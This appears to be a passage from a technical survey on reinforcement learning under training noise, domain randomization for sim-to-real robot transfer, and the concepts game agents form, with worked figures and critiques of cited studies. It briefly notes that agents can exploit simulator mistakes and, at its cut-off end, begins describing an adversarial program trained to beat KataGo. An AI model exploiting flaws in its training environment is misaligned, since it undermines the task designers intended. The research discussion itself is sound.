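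The method also relies heavily on the designer, who has to know which features matter and find every accidental regularity in the program. Jakobi admits that these regularities can be subtle. A controller can't use a helpful real-world feature that the designer left out. Domain randomization, the modern successor to this method, varies a simulator in much the same way for agents that learn by reinforcement.

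### The Indoor-Training Effect

The early robot experiments suggest that noise in training should resemble noise in use. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, however, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found many cases in which agents trained without noise did better in a noisy test than agents trained with it. The name comes from an analogy with tennis, where a beginner might learn the strokes faster indoors than on a windy court.

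The researchers wrote simple grid versions of three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and made 60 variants of them. Because the games were small, a program could list every possible state and calculate the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ exactly. To inject noise, the researchers added a random number $\delta$ to each entry and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1. With the notation slightly simplified,

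$$P_\delta(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{|S|\,P(s' \mid s, a) + \delta_{s'}}{|S| + \sum_{s''} \delta_{s''}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The factor $|S|$ prevents the noise from swamping the ordinary moves in a game with many states. The random numbers came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, and the program drew new ones before each game. Events that the rules forbid then became possible. A ghost in Pac-Man could suddenly jump across the board, for example.

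One group of agents was trained and tested in the noisy game, while the other trained in the original game and met the noise only in testing. The original game also had some randomness, since its ghosts moved at random to neighbouring squares. The researchers averaged results across 500 agents in each condition, each trained for 1,000 games. The agents trained in the original game scored higher on many versions of all three games. With so many agents, even a small gap is statistically significant, so the significance tests give little idea of how much the clean training helped.

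Teleporting ghosts are an odd kind of noise, so Bono and colleagues also changed the games in more meaningful ways, such as how the computer's paddle moves in Pong. The effect appeared again, though the margin was smaller in Pong. MIT News describes a similar check in which the ghosts moved normally but tended to go up and down.

The researchers proposed differences in exploration as the explanation. For each pair of agents, they counted the state-action combinations that only one agent had tried. When the agents had tried mostly the same combinations, the one trained in the clean game usually did as well or better, perhaps because it could learn the rules without interference. When their experience differed a lot, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. In the tennis analogy, a player who has only needed a forehand indoors will struggle if the wind makes a backhand necessary.

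Bono and colleagues report correlations to support the idea that differences in exploration explain the reward gap between clean-trained and noise-trained agents. They define the gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's, and find that it correlates with the difference in exploration at +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. Taken literally, these figures mean that clean training helps more when exploration differs more, which contradicts their own comparison of the two groups of games. The definition most likely has the subtraction the wrong way round. Even with the sign corrected, the correlations don't establish that exploration causes the gap, since an agent that has learned a poor policy will also visit different states.

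Most of the agents were *tabular*, meaning that they stored a separate value for every combination of state and action. What they learned in one state had no effect on any other, so they never learned to treat two states alike and formed no concepts of their own in the sense used here. The result is therefore evidence about how noise affects learning, and only indirectly about which concepts an agent acquires.

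The agents' settings suggest that the noise could have done harm by lowering the stored values of good moves. Each update moved a stored value 5% of the way towards the latest outcome, and an agent lost 200 points when a ghost caught it. If a ghost caught Pac-Man by chance after a good move, that move's value would fall by at least ten points, assuming it was positive before. The agent would have to return to that exact state to correct the error.

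### Evidence from deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which, unlike the table, generalizes from one state to others. In a longer 2024 version of their paper, Bono and colleagues also tested 50 such agents per condition, each trained for 10,000 games. The effect held, but they ran this test only on Pac-Man.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues had earlier found a similar result in simulation. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), they trained deep reinforcement learning agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. At every noise level in the test, agents trained with noisy observations did worse than agents trained without noise.

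The closest recent study is Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to control three simulated bodies and added noise to either the agents' observations or their actions. Even mild observation noise seriously reduced performance on the two harder tasks, which were making a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk. Action noise noticeably reduced performance only at high levels. The study mainly compares learning methods at each noise level, so it is more useful as evidence about why noisy training fails than as a replication of the Indoor-Training Effect.

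The puzzle is that random errors with an average of zero ought to cancel out over a million steps of training. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that they don't cancel because networks lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning from new data. A network that has fitted its first few noisy experiences too closely gives them more weight than later ones. To measure plasticity, the researchers gave a partly trained network small random changes to its own outputs as new targets. They then calculated

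$$\frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}},$$

where $L$ is the network's error on those targets before and after a fixed number of training steps. A value near 1 means that the network can still learn almost anything new.

If the suspicion was right, methods that restore plasticity should help more when there is more noise. One such method wipes the network every 200,000 steps and lets it relearn from stored experience. Averaged over the three tasks, its advantage grew with the noise in the observations. But lost plasticity didn't explain all the results. On the four-legged robot with strong noise, the ordinary agent's estimates of future reward grew out of control, and training never recovered. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise kept the networks more plastic but didn't clearly improve the score.

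These results suggest that the harm from noisy training comes partly from the limitations of current algorithms. A better algorithm might lose less by training under noise, which would weaken the case for clean training.

### When noise changes the best plan

The cliff example helps reconcile the robot experiments with the games. When the edge is slippery, an agent trained without noise would choose a route worth about −65 over the inland route, which is worth 6. No amount of training without noise would correct this, because the inland route is never better in the noise-free world.

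Suppose instead that trapdoors open at random, giving every step on either route a 10% chance of a fall. The edge route is still worth about −65, but the inland route is now worth about −80 because it has more steps on which the agent could fall. The shorter edge route is therefore best with or without this noise, and an agent trained without noise has already learned to take it.

An agent that trains without noise can tell which route is better after trying each one once. The agent that trains among the trapdoors has a harder time because the outcome of any single walk is mostly luck. It would need about 86 tries of each route before the difference between the averages was twice its standard error. If training stops early, or the algorithm gives too much weight to the first few walks, the agent may well settle on the wrong route.

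The noise in a real robot's wheels is like the slippery edge, because it ruins exact turns but does little harm to a robot that watches for obstacles on both sides. The noise injected into the Atari games was probably more like the trapdoors. It could put a ghost almost anywhere, so the agent could do little to prepare, and it made each game a less reliable guide to which moves were good. This interpretation goes beyond what Bono and colleagues tested, but it fits their finding about exploration. Training without noise should be enough when the noisy game needs the same moves in the same situations, but not when noise puts the agent in situations it didn't meet in training.

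On this account, if real-world noise would change what an agent ought to do, the agent has to encounter that noise during training, though perhaps not from the beginning. Tests on language-model agents have given mixed results so far. In *ENVS* (2026), agents trained with one standard method solved 21.7% of noisy computer tasks after noisy training and 23.7% after clean training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) introduced noise on a schedule and improved results in both noisy and clean tests.

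## Domain randomization: varying the simulator until reality is one more variant

Designers seldom know exactly which real-world conditions an agent needs to encounter in training. In *domain randomization*, they train the agent in many randomly altered versions of a simulator and hope that reality falls within the range of variation. Jakobi's envelope of noise was an early form of the idea, and most of the later evidence also comes from robots.

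### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) traces the differences between simulated and real robots to several sources. Perception differs because a rendered image never quite matches what a camera records. Dynamics, meaning what happens when the robot acts, differ because simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify the physics of contact, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real object. Actuation, or how faithfully the motors carry out the policy's commands, differs because a real motor responds after a delay and its gears have some slack.

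Some of these errors are wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient that is too low. Others come from effects that the simulator leaves out. Few simulators include wear, for example, or the loss of motor power as a battery drains. Randomization deals most directly with wrong numbers, because designers can only vary terms that the simulator already has.

Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap", and the resulting change in a policy's reward the "performance gap". They point out that a policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it tolerates the differences. They also say that transfer aims to minimize the performance gap. Taken literally, that aim is too weak, since a robot that fails equally often in simulation and reality has no performance gap.

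### Random textures and random physics

The best-known early success was in perception. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained neural networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. All the training images for this task came from a crude renderer that gave every surface a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The lights, the camera position and up to ten distracting objects also changed from image to image. On real webcam photographs, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

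Varying the textures mattered more than adding random noise to the images. Performance fell sharply when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 textures, but leaving out the noise raised the error only from 1.8 to 1.9 cm when other objects were on the table. Because colours changed constantly, a network could identify an object only by its shape and size, and couldn't use colour even where it would have helped.

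Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the method to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. Let $\mu$ be the simulator's adjustable numbers, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the designers draw them. The policy $\pi$ should maximize

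$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big],$$

where $J(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the policy collects on average in one attempt when the simulator's numbers are $\mu$. This inner average is the ordinary target of reinforcement learning in one simulator, and the outer one runs over all the simulators that the designers might draw. The real world appears nowhere in the formula.

Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm, for instance, ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value. Training repeated the following steps:

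1. Draw a target position and a new set of parameters $\mu$.
2. Run the policy for 100 steps, about four seconds. Most of the parameters stay fixed throughout, while the sensor noise and the time between actions vary at every step.
3. Score each step 0 if the puck is within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, then store the attempt.
4. Draw a stored attempt. With probability 0.8, replace its target with a place that the puck did reach and score it again, so that a failed push still provides an example of success.
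5. Update a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Then adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

The critic receives $\mu$ as an input, but the policy does not, because the true values will be unknown on the real robot. Training used about 100 million simulated steps and took eight hours on 100 processor cores. The researchers then tested the policies on a real arm without further training.

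| What varied in training | Memory in the policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0% | 10 |
| All parameters | None | 67% | 12 |
| All parameters | Last eight states and actions | 70% | 20 |
| All parameters | Learned memory | 89% | 28 |
| All except link masses | Learned memory | 64% | 22 |
| All except puck friction | Learned memory | 48% | 27 |
| All except action timing | Learned memory | 29% | 17 |
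| All except sensor noise | Learned memory | 25% | 12 |

Randomization clearly helped, but the advantage of memory is less certain because, with so few trials, the gap between 89% and 67% is only about 1.4 standard errors. The losses from leaving out sensor noise or variable timing are much too large to be due to chance. Noise made little difference to Tobin's networks, which judged each image separately. It probably mattered more here because a robot's mistakes change what it observes next, so small errors can build up.

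### Letting the ranges grow

Choosing the ranges by hand takes long cycles of adjustment and testing. A team at OpenAI automated the choice for a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Training begins in a single simulator, with values measured on the real hand. Every so often, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the average score is above an upper threshold, the range widens by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the range shrinks. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 in reality.

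The best policy, which had trained for months, completed sequences with 15 face rotations in 60% of attempts and sequences with 26 rotations in 20%. Almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 rotations. In these tests the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the success rates fell to 20% and 0%. Each success rate is based on only ten attempts.

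That policy averaged 26.8 moves, compared with 1.8 for the one with hand-chosen ranges, but it also had far more training. A fairer comparison comes from an easier task, turning a block to a requested orientation, where training time was equal. Automatic widening gave 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for hand-chosen ranges.

Randomization made an even bigger difference to the network that tracked the cube by camera. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. A uniformly random guess would be off by about 126° on average, so the network's concept of orientation was useless outside the simulator. A network trained with randomization was off by 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

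### Ignoring a factor or working out its value

Randomization can change a policy's concepts by training it to ignore some properties and estimate others. Suppose the simulated kitchens vary in tile colour and in how well the mop grips the floor. Tile colour doesn't affect whether a patch is wet, so the robot does best to ignore it. The mop's grip affects how hard the robot should press, so a robot that could work out the grip would mop better.

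*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal version of the first case. An image $o(x, e)$ depends on relevant properties $x$ and irrelevant properties $e$, and the network has to predict a label $y$ from the image. Training minimizes the average error over random draws of $x$ and $e$. If $y$ does not depend on $e$, this favours predictions that don't depend on $e$ either. The designer decides beforehand which properties count as relevant, so some of the human category is built into the training.

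In the second case the policy needs memory. Suppose the robot has to remove 100 identical marks from a floor. On half of the simulated floors only a gentle stroke works, on the other half only a firm stroke does, and the floors look the same. A policy without memory must choose a gentle stroke with the same probability $p$ for every mark. On average it will remove $100p$ marks from one kind of floor and $100(1-p)$ from the other, so it will leave at least half the marks on one of them. A policy with memory can try one stroke and switch if it doesn't work, so it wastes at most one stroke.

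Akkaya and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the robot hand. In simulation, the policy's first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether a cube was larger or smaller than average. It was right more than 80% of the time for size, but only 50–60% of the time for mass, compared with 50% for guessing.

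The policy's memory seems to keep the properties that affect how it should act. Mass was easier to read from the memory of the block-turning policy, and the researchers suggest this is because that policy tosses the block, so weight matters more. Being able to read a property from memory doesn't prove that the policy uses it, and use is the test for a concept. The slowdown after the memory was erased is better evidence of use, though it doesn't show that the policy uses size in particular.

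### A guarantee and its assumptions

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that randomization can work without any real data. Its model has $M$ simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, though nobody knows which. The agent sees the full state, acts for $H$ steps and receives a reward of at most 1 per step. The agent's gap is the best possible policy's total reward in the real world minus the agent's own total reward there. Under this definition, unlike that of the performance gap, a robot that fails everywhere has a large gap.

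Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward over the simulators, among all policies that can use memory. They also assume that from any state the agent can reach any other within $D$ steps on average, if it acts well. The gap is then at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

This grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss per step approaches zero as the task gets longer. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the agent can identify the one that matches reality, and the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$.

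Part of the proof starts from the assumption that some policy with memory, such as the one that tries both strokes, loses at most $C$ compared with the best policy for each simulator. Randomization finds the policy with the best average reward, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across the $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. No loss is negative, so its loss in the simulator that matches reality is at most $MC$.

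The condition about reaching every state rules out irreversible mistakes. Without it, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. The condition fails for many robots, since a hand can drop its cube and a fall can break a leg.

The bound is also too loose to use in practice. If we ignore the unknown constant, then with 100 simulators and $D = 10$, the bound falls below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 2.6 billion steps. At the robot hand's rate of 12.5 steps per second, that would take almost seven years.

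For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues require that a policy's reward change smoothly between simulators close to the real one. They divide a similar bound by the probability of drawing one of those simulators. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges makes that probability about a thousand times smaller, so the guarantee weakens as the ranges widen. Wider ranges still improved the robot hand's performance, perhaps because they included real conditions that the narrower ranges missed, or because the policy learned something that applied across many simulators.

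### Omissions and excessive ranges

Randomization gives little protection against a factor designers forget to vary. When Tobin and colleagues trained without distracting objects, the error on photographs that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The error on photographs of a single object hardly changed, so a test without clutter would not have revealed the problem.

A similar omission damaged the equipment in Xu and Tran (2026), *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. The researchers trained one controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and another to swing the pole up from below. Both learned in simulators with fixed, noise-free physics. The balancing controller worked on the real cart. The swing-up controller switched the motor voltage from almost −10 to almost +10 volts in under a twentieth of a second, and a plastic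 wheel broke after about two seconds. The simulated wheels could not slip or break. The researchers then smoothed the commands with a filter, randomized the simulator's physics and gradually widened the ranges. In every experiment, the new controller swung the pole high enough for the balancing controller to take over.

Very wide ranges can also make a robot too cautious. If it trains on everything from dry tiles to ice, it may creep across every floor, especially if it can't tell which kind it is on. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared wide ranges with measurement, using a second simulator in place of a real pendulum. The pendulum's true mass was 2.0 and its true length was 1.5, but the initial guess for both was 1.0. Scores were negative, and higher was better.

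Training on the initial guess gave a score of −771. Training on ranges from 0.3 to 3.0, which included the true values, gave −749. The researchers also used *system identification*, estimating the mass and length from ten trial runs. Training on those estimates alone raised the score to −344. Randomizing around the estimates by up to 50% made the score significantly worse.

The experiment's setup favoured measurement over randomization, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly once they were correct. The learning algorithm, in its usual form, also produces policies without memory, so the agents had little opportunity to identify which pendulum they were controlling. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable when no choice of parameters would make the simulator correct.

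### Categories that the simulator lacks

A programmer could vary the lighting, the floor and the colour of spills endlessly without producing a dog's water bowl. This violates the theorem's first assumption, because reality is no longer one of the simulators.

An object missing from the simulator does no harm if its effects resemble something that training varied. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, and the robot still succeeded 91% of the time. The packet mainly changed how the puck slid, and the policy had experienced many kinds of sliding. The robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together. The dog's bowl is different because it changes which water the robot should leave alone, and practice with slippery floors gives the robot no evidence about that.

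Designers can add bowls and towels to the simulator once they think of them. But they also have to penalize the robot for mopping up the dog's water, which means they are supplying the boundary of the human concept themselves.

### Fitting simulators to real data

One response to these limits is to set the ranges from real data. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that finds the distribution of simulator parameters that makes a set of recorded real transitions most likely. They prove that, with enough data, the distribution shrinks to a single point at the true values, so randomization becomes system identification. The proof assumes that the true system is one of the simulators and that the data can distinguish it from every mixture of the others. The guarantee therefore covers an unknown friction coefficient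 but not an effect that the simulator lacks.

Engineers can also replace part of the simulator with a network trained on real measurements. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a four-legged robot whose designers did this for its motors. Its policies worked on the real robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall. Another four-legged robot needed a better motor model as well as randomized dynamics before its policies transferred.

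Adversarial training reduces the guesswork in choosing disturbances. A second network, the adversary, learns to apply the forces that most disrupt the robot's movement, and the robot learns to withstand them. The adversary can still apply only the kinds of force its designers allow. According to He and Xu, the resulting caution is worthwhile when failure is expensive and the real conditions are unknown, and wasteful otherwise.

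A more ambitious proposal is to learn the whole simulator. A *world model* is a network that predicts what an agent's actions will lead to. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as estimating the probability of each combination of next state, next observation and reward, given the current state and action. An agent can then train inside these predictions. A model trained on recordings of real kitchens might include towels and bowls that no programmer thought of.

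But a simulator learned from recordings may still miss anything rare in them, and its errors build up when it predicts from its own earlier predictions. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, only 37% of 100-step predictions would be free of one. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors and transfer to the real world as unsolved problems. An agent trained in a learned simulator could also exploit the simulator's mistakes, as agents do in hand-written ones.

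Fine-tuning on real data corrects the policy directly. He and Xu describe a grasping system that succeeded 70% of the time after training in simulation and 91% after a further 5,000 real grasps, which was comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real attempts. The robot had evidently learned most of what it needed in simulation, but it needed real experience to correct the remaining errors.

### How well transfer works now

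Walking and flying robots provide some of the strongest results. Thousands of simulated robots can now train at once on a graphics processor, and a four-legged robot can learn to cross rough ground in about twenty minutes. A racing drone trained in simulation, with corrections from real flights, beat human champions. A humanoid described by He and Xu walked outdoors without any real-world training and used its recent observations to adapt to disturbances.

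Results are less settled for tasks that depend on cameras or touch. One recent system trained policies on simulated images rendered from detailed reconstructions of real scenes. These policies succeeded in 86.25% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data, so they failed more than five times as often. Touch is harder because simulators model contact poorly. He and Xu expect randomization to work less reliably for touch than for vision, but found no controlled study that tests this.

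The published successes may also depend on a particular laboratory. He and Xu graded the main claim in each of 185 papers and found no independent replication that met their definition. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated the effect of whatever the robot had transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. When the OpenAI team reran one of its older policies after changing the equipment and the simulation, the policy's average fell from 18.8 to 4.0 successes in a row at turning a block on the real hand.

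These results are mainly evidence of predictive fit under the tested conditions. The robot hand had learned enough about how cubes move to turn a real one. It had little opportunity to pursue the wrong goal, since a conventional solving program gave it each move. Tobin's experiments provide some evidence of boundary fit, because the networks distinguished a target from other objects on real tables. But people had chosen the targets, and every simulated training image was labeled with the target's true position. Researchers seldom test whether groupings that robots form for themselves match human ones.

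## Which concepts game-playing agents form

Games are a good place to study the concepts that agents form on their own. Researchers can generate as many test cases as they want, and players have already named many of the concepts that matter in chess and Go. The agent also faces the same rules in training and in use, so an inaccurate simulator can't be the reason one of its concepts fails.

### How many levels an agent needs

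An agent that scores well on its training levels may have learned to play the game or memorized which buttons to press and when. Researchers can tell the difference with procedural generation, in which the game builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of seeds, test it on levels from other seeds, and measure the gap between the two scores.

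*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Saws, enemies and other hazards lie in between, and touching one ends the attempt. The table shows the average percentage of levels completed over five runs, for the better of the paper's two main networks.

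| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents that trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. Much of what they had learned evidently applied only to the levels they trained on. The number of levels needed to prevent this depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 32,000 mazes still did 5.5 percentage points worse on new mazes than on the training mazes, and the gap closed only with 128,000 training mazes.

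The CoinRun study also tested whether randomness could make up for a lack of levels. The researchers trained an agent on 500 levels and sometimes replaced its action with a random one. This improved results on unseen levels more than several standard remedies for memorization, though the agent also trained twice as long as it did with some of them. Randomness probably helped because a memorized sequence of button presses stops working once a random action moves the character off its usual path. But Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments in which similar kinds of randomness often failed to prevent memorization.

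A later benchmark, Procgen, extended the test to 16 games that have varied levels but no noise, because their rules contain no randomness. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as many older games present them. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), leading algorithms still left significant gaps in all 16 games under the standard test, which allows 200 training levels in easy mode and 500 in hard mode.

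Unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels and share its regularities, so a small gap in performance between the two doesn't show what the agent is responding to. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent could complete every level without distinguishing the coin from the wall behind it.

### The diversity hypothesis

Finding out what a CoinRun agent does distinguish requires looking inside its network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for about two billion steps on freshly generated levels. At each moment, the network estimated the agent's chance of reaching the coin, and the researchers worked out which parts of an inner layer contributed to that estimate.

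Let $a$ be the list of numbers that the layer produces for one image, and $F(a)$ the resulting estimate. The contribution of the number $a_i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(t a)\, dt.$$

The method raises all the numbers together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's contribution to the estimate along the way. The contributions sum to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole change in the estimate. The researchers then grouped numbers that tended to contribute together into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen where each feature was strongest.

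Several features matched objects that a person would name, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the features instead responded to irrelevant background objects, and the agent's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorized how many steps remained.

Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis* to explain this, which holds that features people can recognize tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. Without variety, a network gains nothing from learning general features. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the recognizable features were in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorized combinations of colours. Its rules never change, and the later layers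 contained hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told how many levels it had trained on. These are the averages across agents and raters:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
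|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Recognizable features and success on new levels clearly increase together overall, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels the agents improved on new levels while their features became no easier to recognize. The ratings were also subjective, ranging from 4% to 53% at 100 training levels. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They note that the raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth an agent's estimates were, and that the raters stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

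One of their experiments suggests that it needs refining. They varied the game's appearance by generating new images for the objects and adding noise to the picture. Neither change made it noticeably easier to generate images of what the network's features respond to. They suspect that an agent can still complete the game by picking out small arrangements of pixels. If so, variety changes an agent's concepts only when the agent can no longer do the task with the ones it has.

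### Testing whether an agent uses a concept

A feature that looks like "coin" to a person may not respond to exactly the things a person would call coins. In one frame, the CoinRun agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall.

A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict some property of the situation, such as whether a saw is on the screen, from the network's internal activity. If it predicts well in new cases, the information is available inside the network, but the rest of the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something else that occurs alongside the property. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a probe for coins could succeed in ordinary levels even if the network represented only the wall. A complicated probe can even compute a property that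 the network has not computed, so researchers usually prefer simple ones.

In an *intervention*, researchers change a network's internal activity and observe how the agent's behaviour changes. Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the feature for saws. The share of attempts ended by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other causes of failure hardly changed. The agent had therefore been using the feature. When the researchers instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, saws ended 32.20% of attempts, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

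Researchers can also put an agent in situations where two possible concepts would lead to different behaviour, and watch what it does. When they moved the coin in CoinRun, for instance, some agents ran past it to the end of the level. Such a test can reveal which distinction matters for the agent's behaviour, but only if someone has thought of the right alternative concept to test.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

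AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so finding human concepts in its network would be more surprising than finding them in an image classifier, which learns from categories that people chose. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network for well over a hundred human concepts, from simple facts about pawns to the safety of the king. Many of these concepts came from the formulas that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions.

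The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept $c$ and each of the network's 20 main layers, they trained a linear probe $w^\top z + b$, where $z$ is the layer's 16,384 outputs. They chose $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|w\|_1 + |b|\right).$$

The second term penalizes large weights, so the probe has to rely on only a few outputs. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers passed the linear prediction through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. They then tested the probes on new positions and compared them with probes given only the raw board.

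Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the board, so the network had partly computed them. From the tenth layer onwards, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. But some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to find anywhere in the network.

In 12 of the probe's worst predictions, it scored White much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave captures out of its formula because it searches further ahead whenever pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero may stop searching halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to take captures into account. Two programs can therefore differ on which positions count as good because they use the concept differently.

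McGrath and colleagues are explicit that their probes show correlation and not use. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* adds an intervention. The researchers found a direction $v$ in the network's activity for each of several strategic themes, then pushed the activity $z$ towards it:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}v,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the push. This could improve AlphaZero's performance on puzzles that required the theme, and the improvement was largest for the directions that best identified the theme in new positions.

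The main aim of that study was to find concepts that people don't have. The researchers looked for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of the network to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that AlphaZero's games represent the direction better than human games did.

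Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. Each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, and together the players solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four players studied AlphaZero's moves, so they may have improved partly by learning its general style, and the new puzzles may have been easier.

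One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, so that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterward. Another player found a move based on gaining space in the first test but missed a similar idea later. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero doesn't share human players' rules of thumb about which ideas to prioritize, such as getting the king to safety early.

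AlphaZero's training was therefore clean in several ways, yet it produced many concepts that people recognize and some that they could learn. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least within chess. The training was also varied, because the program chose some self-play moves at random to produce a wider range of games. But AlphaZero plays the game it trained on, so its success provides no evidence that such concepts would still apply in a different world.

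### Go programs and encircling groups

A concept can fail badly even in the game where it was learned, as happened in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A strong player must judge which groups are safe. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned this mainly through self-play and was far better than any human.

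In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position, but could not see the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

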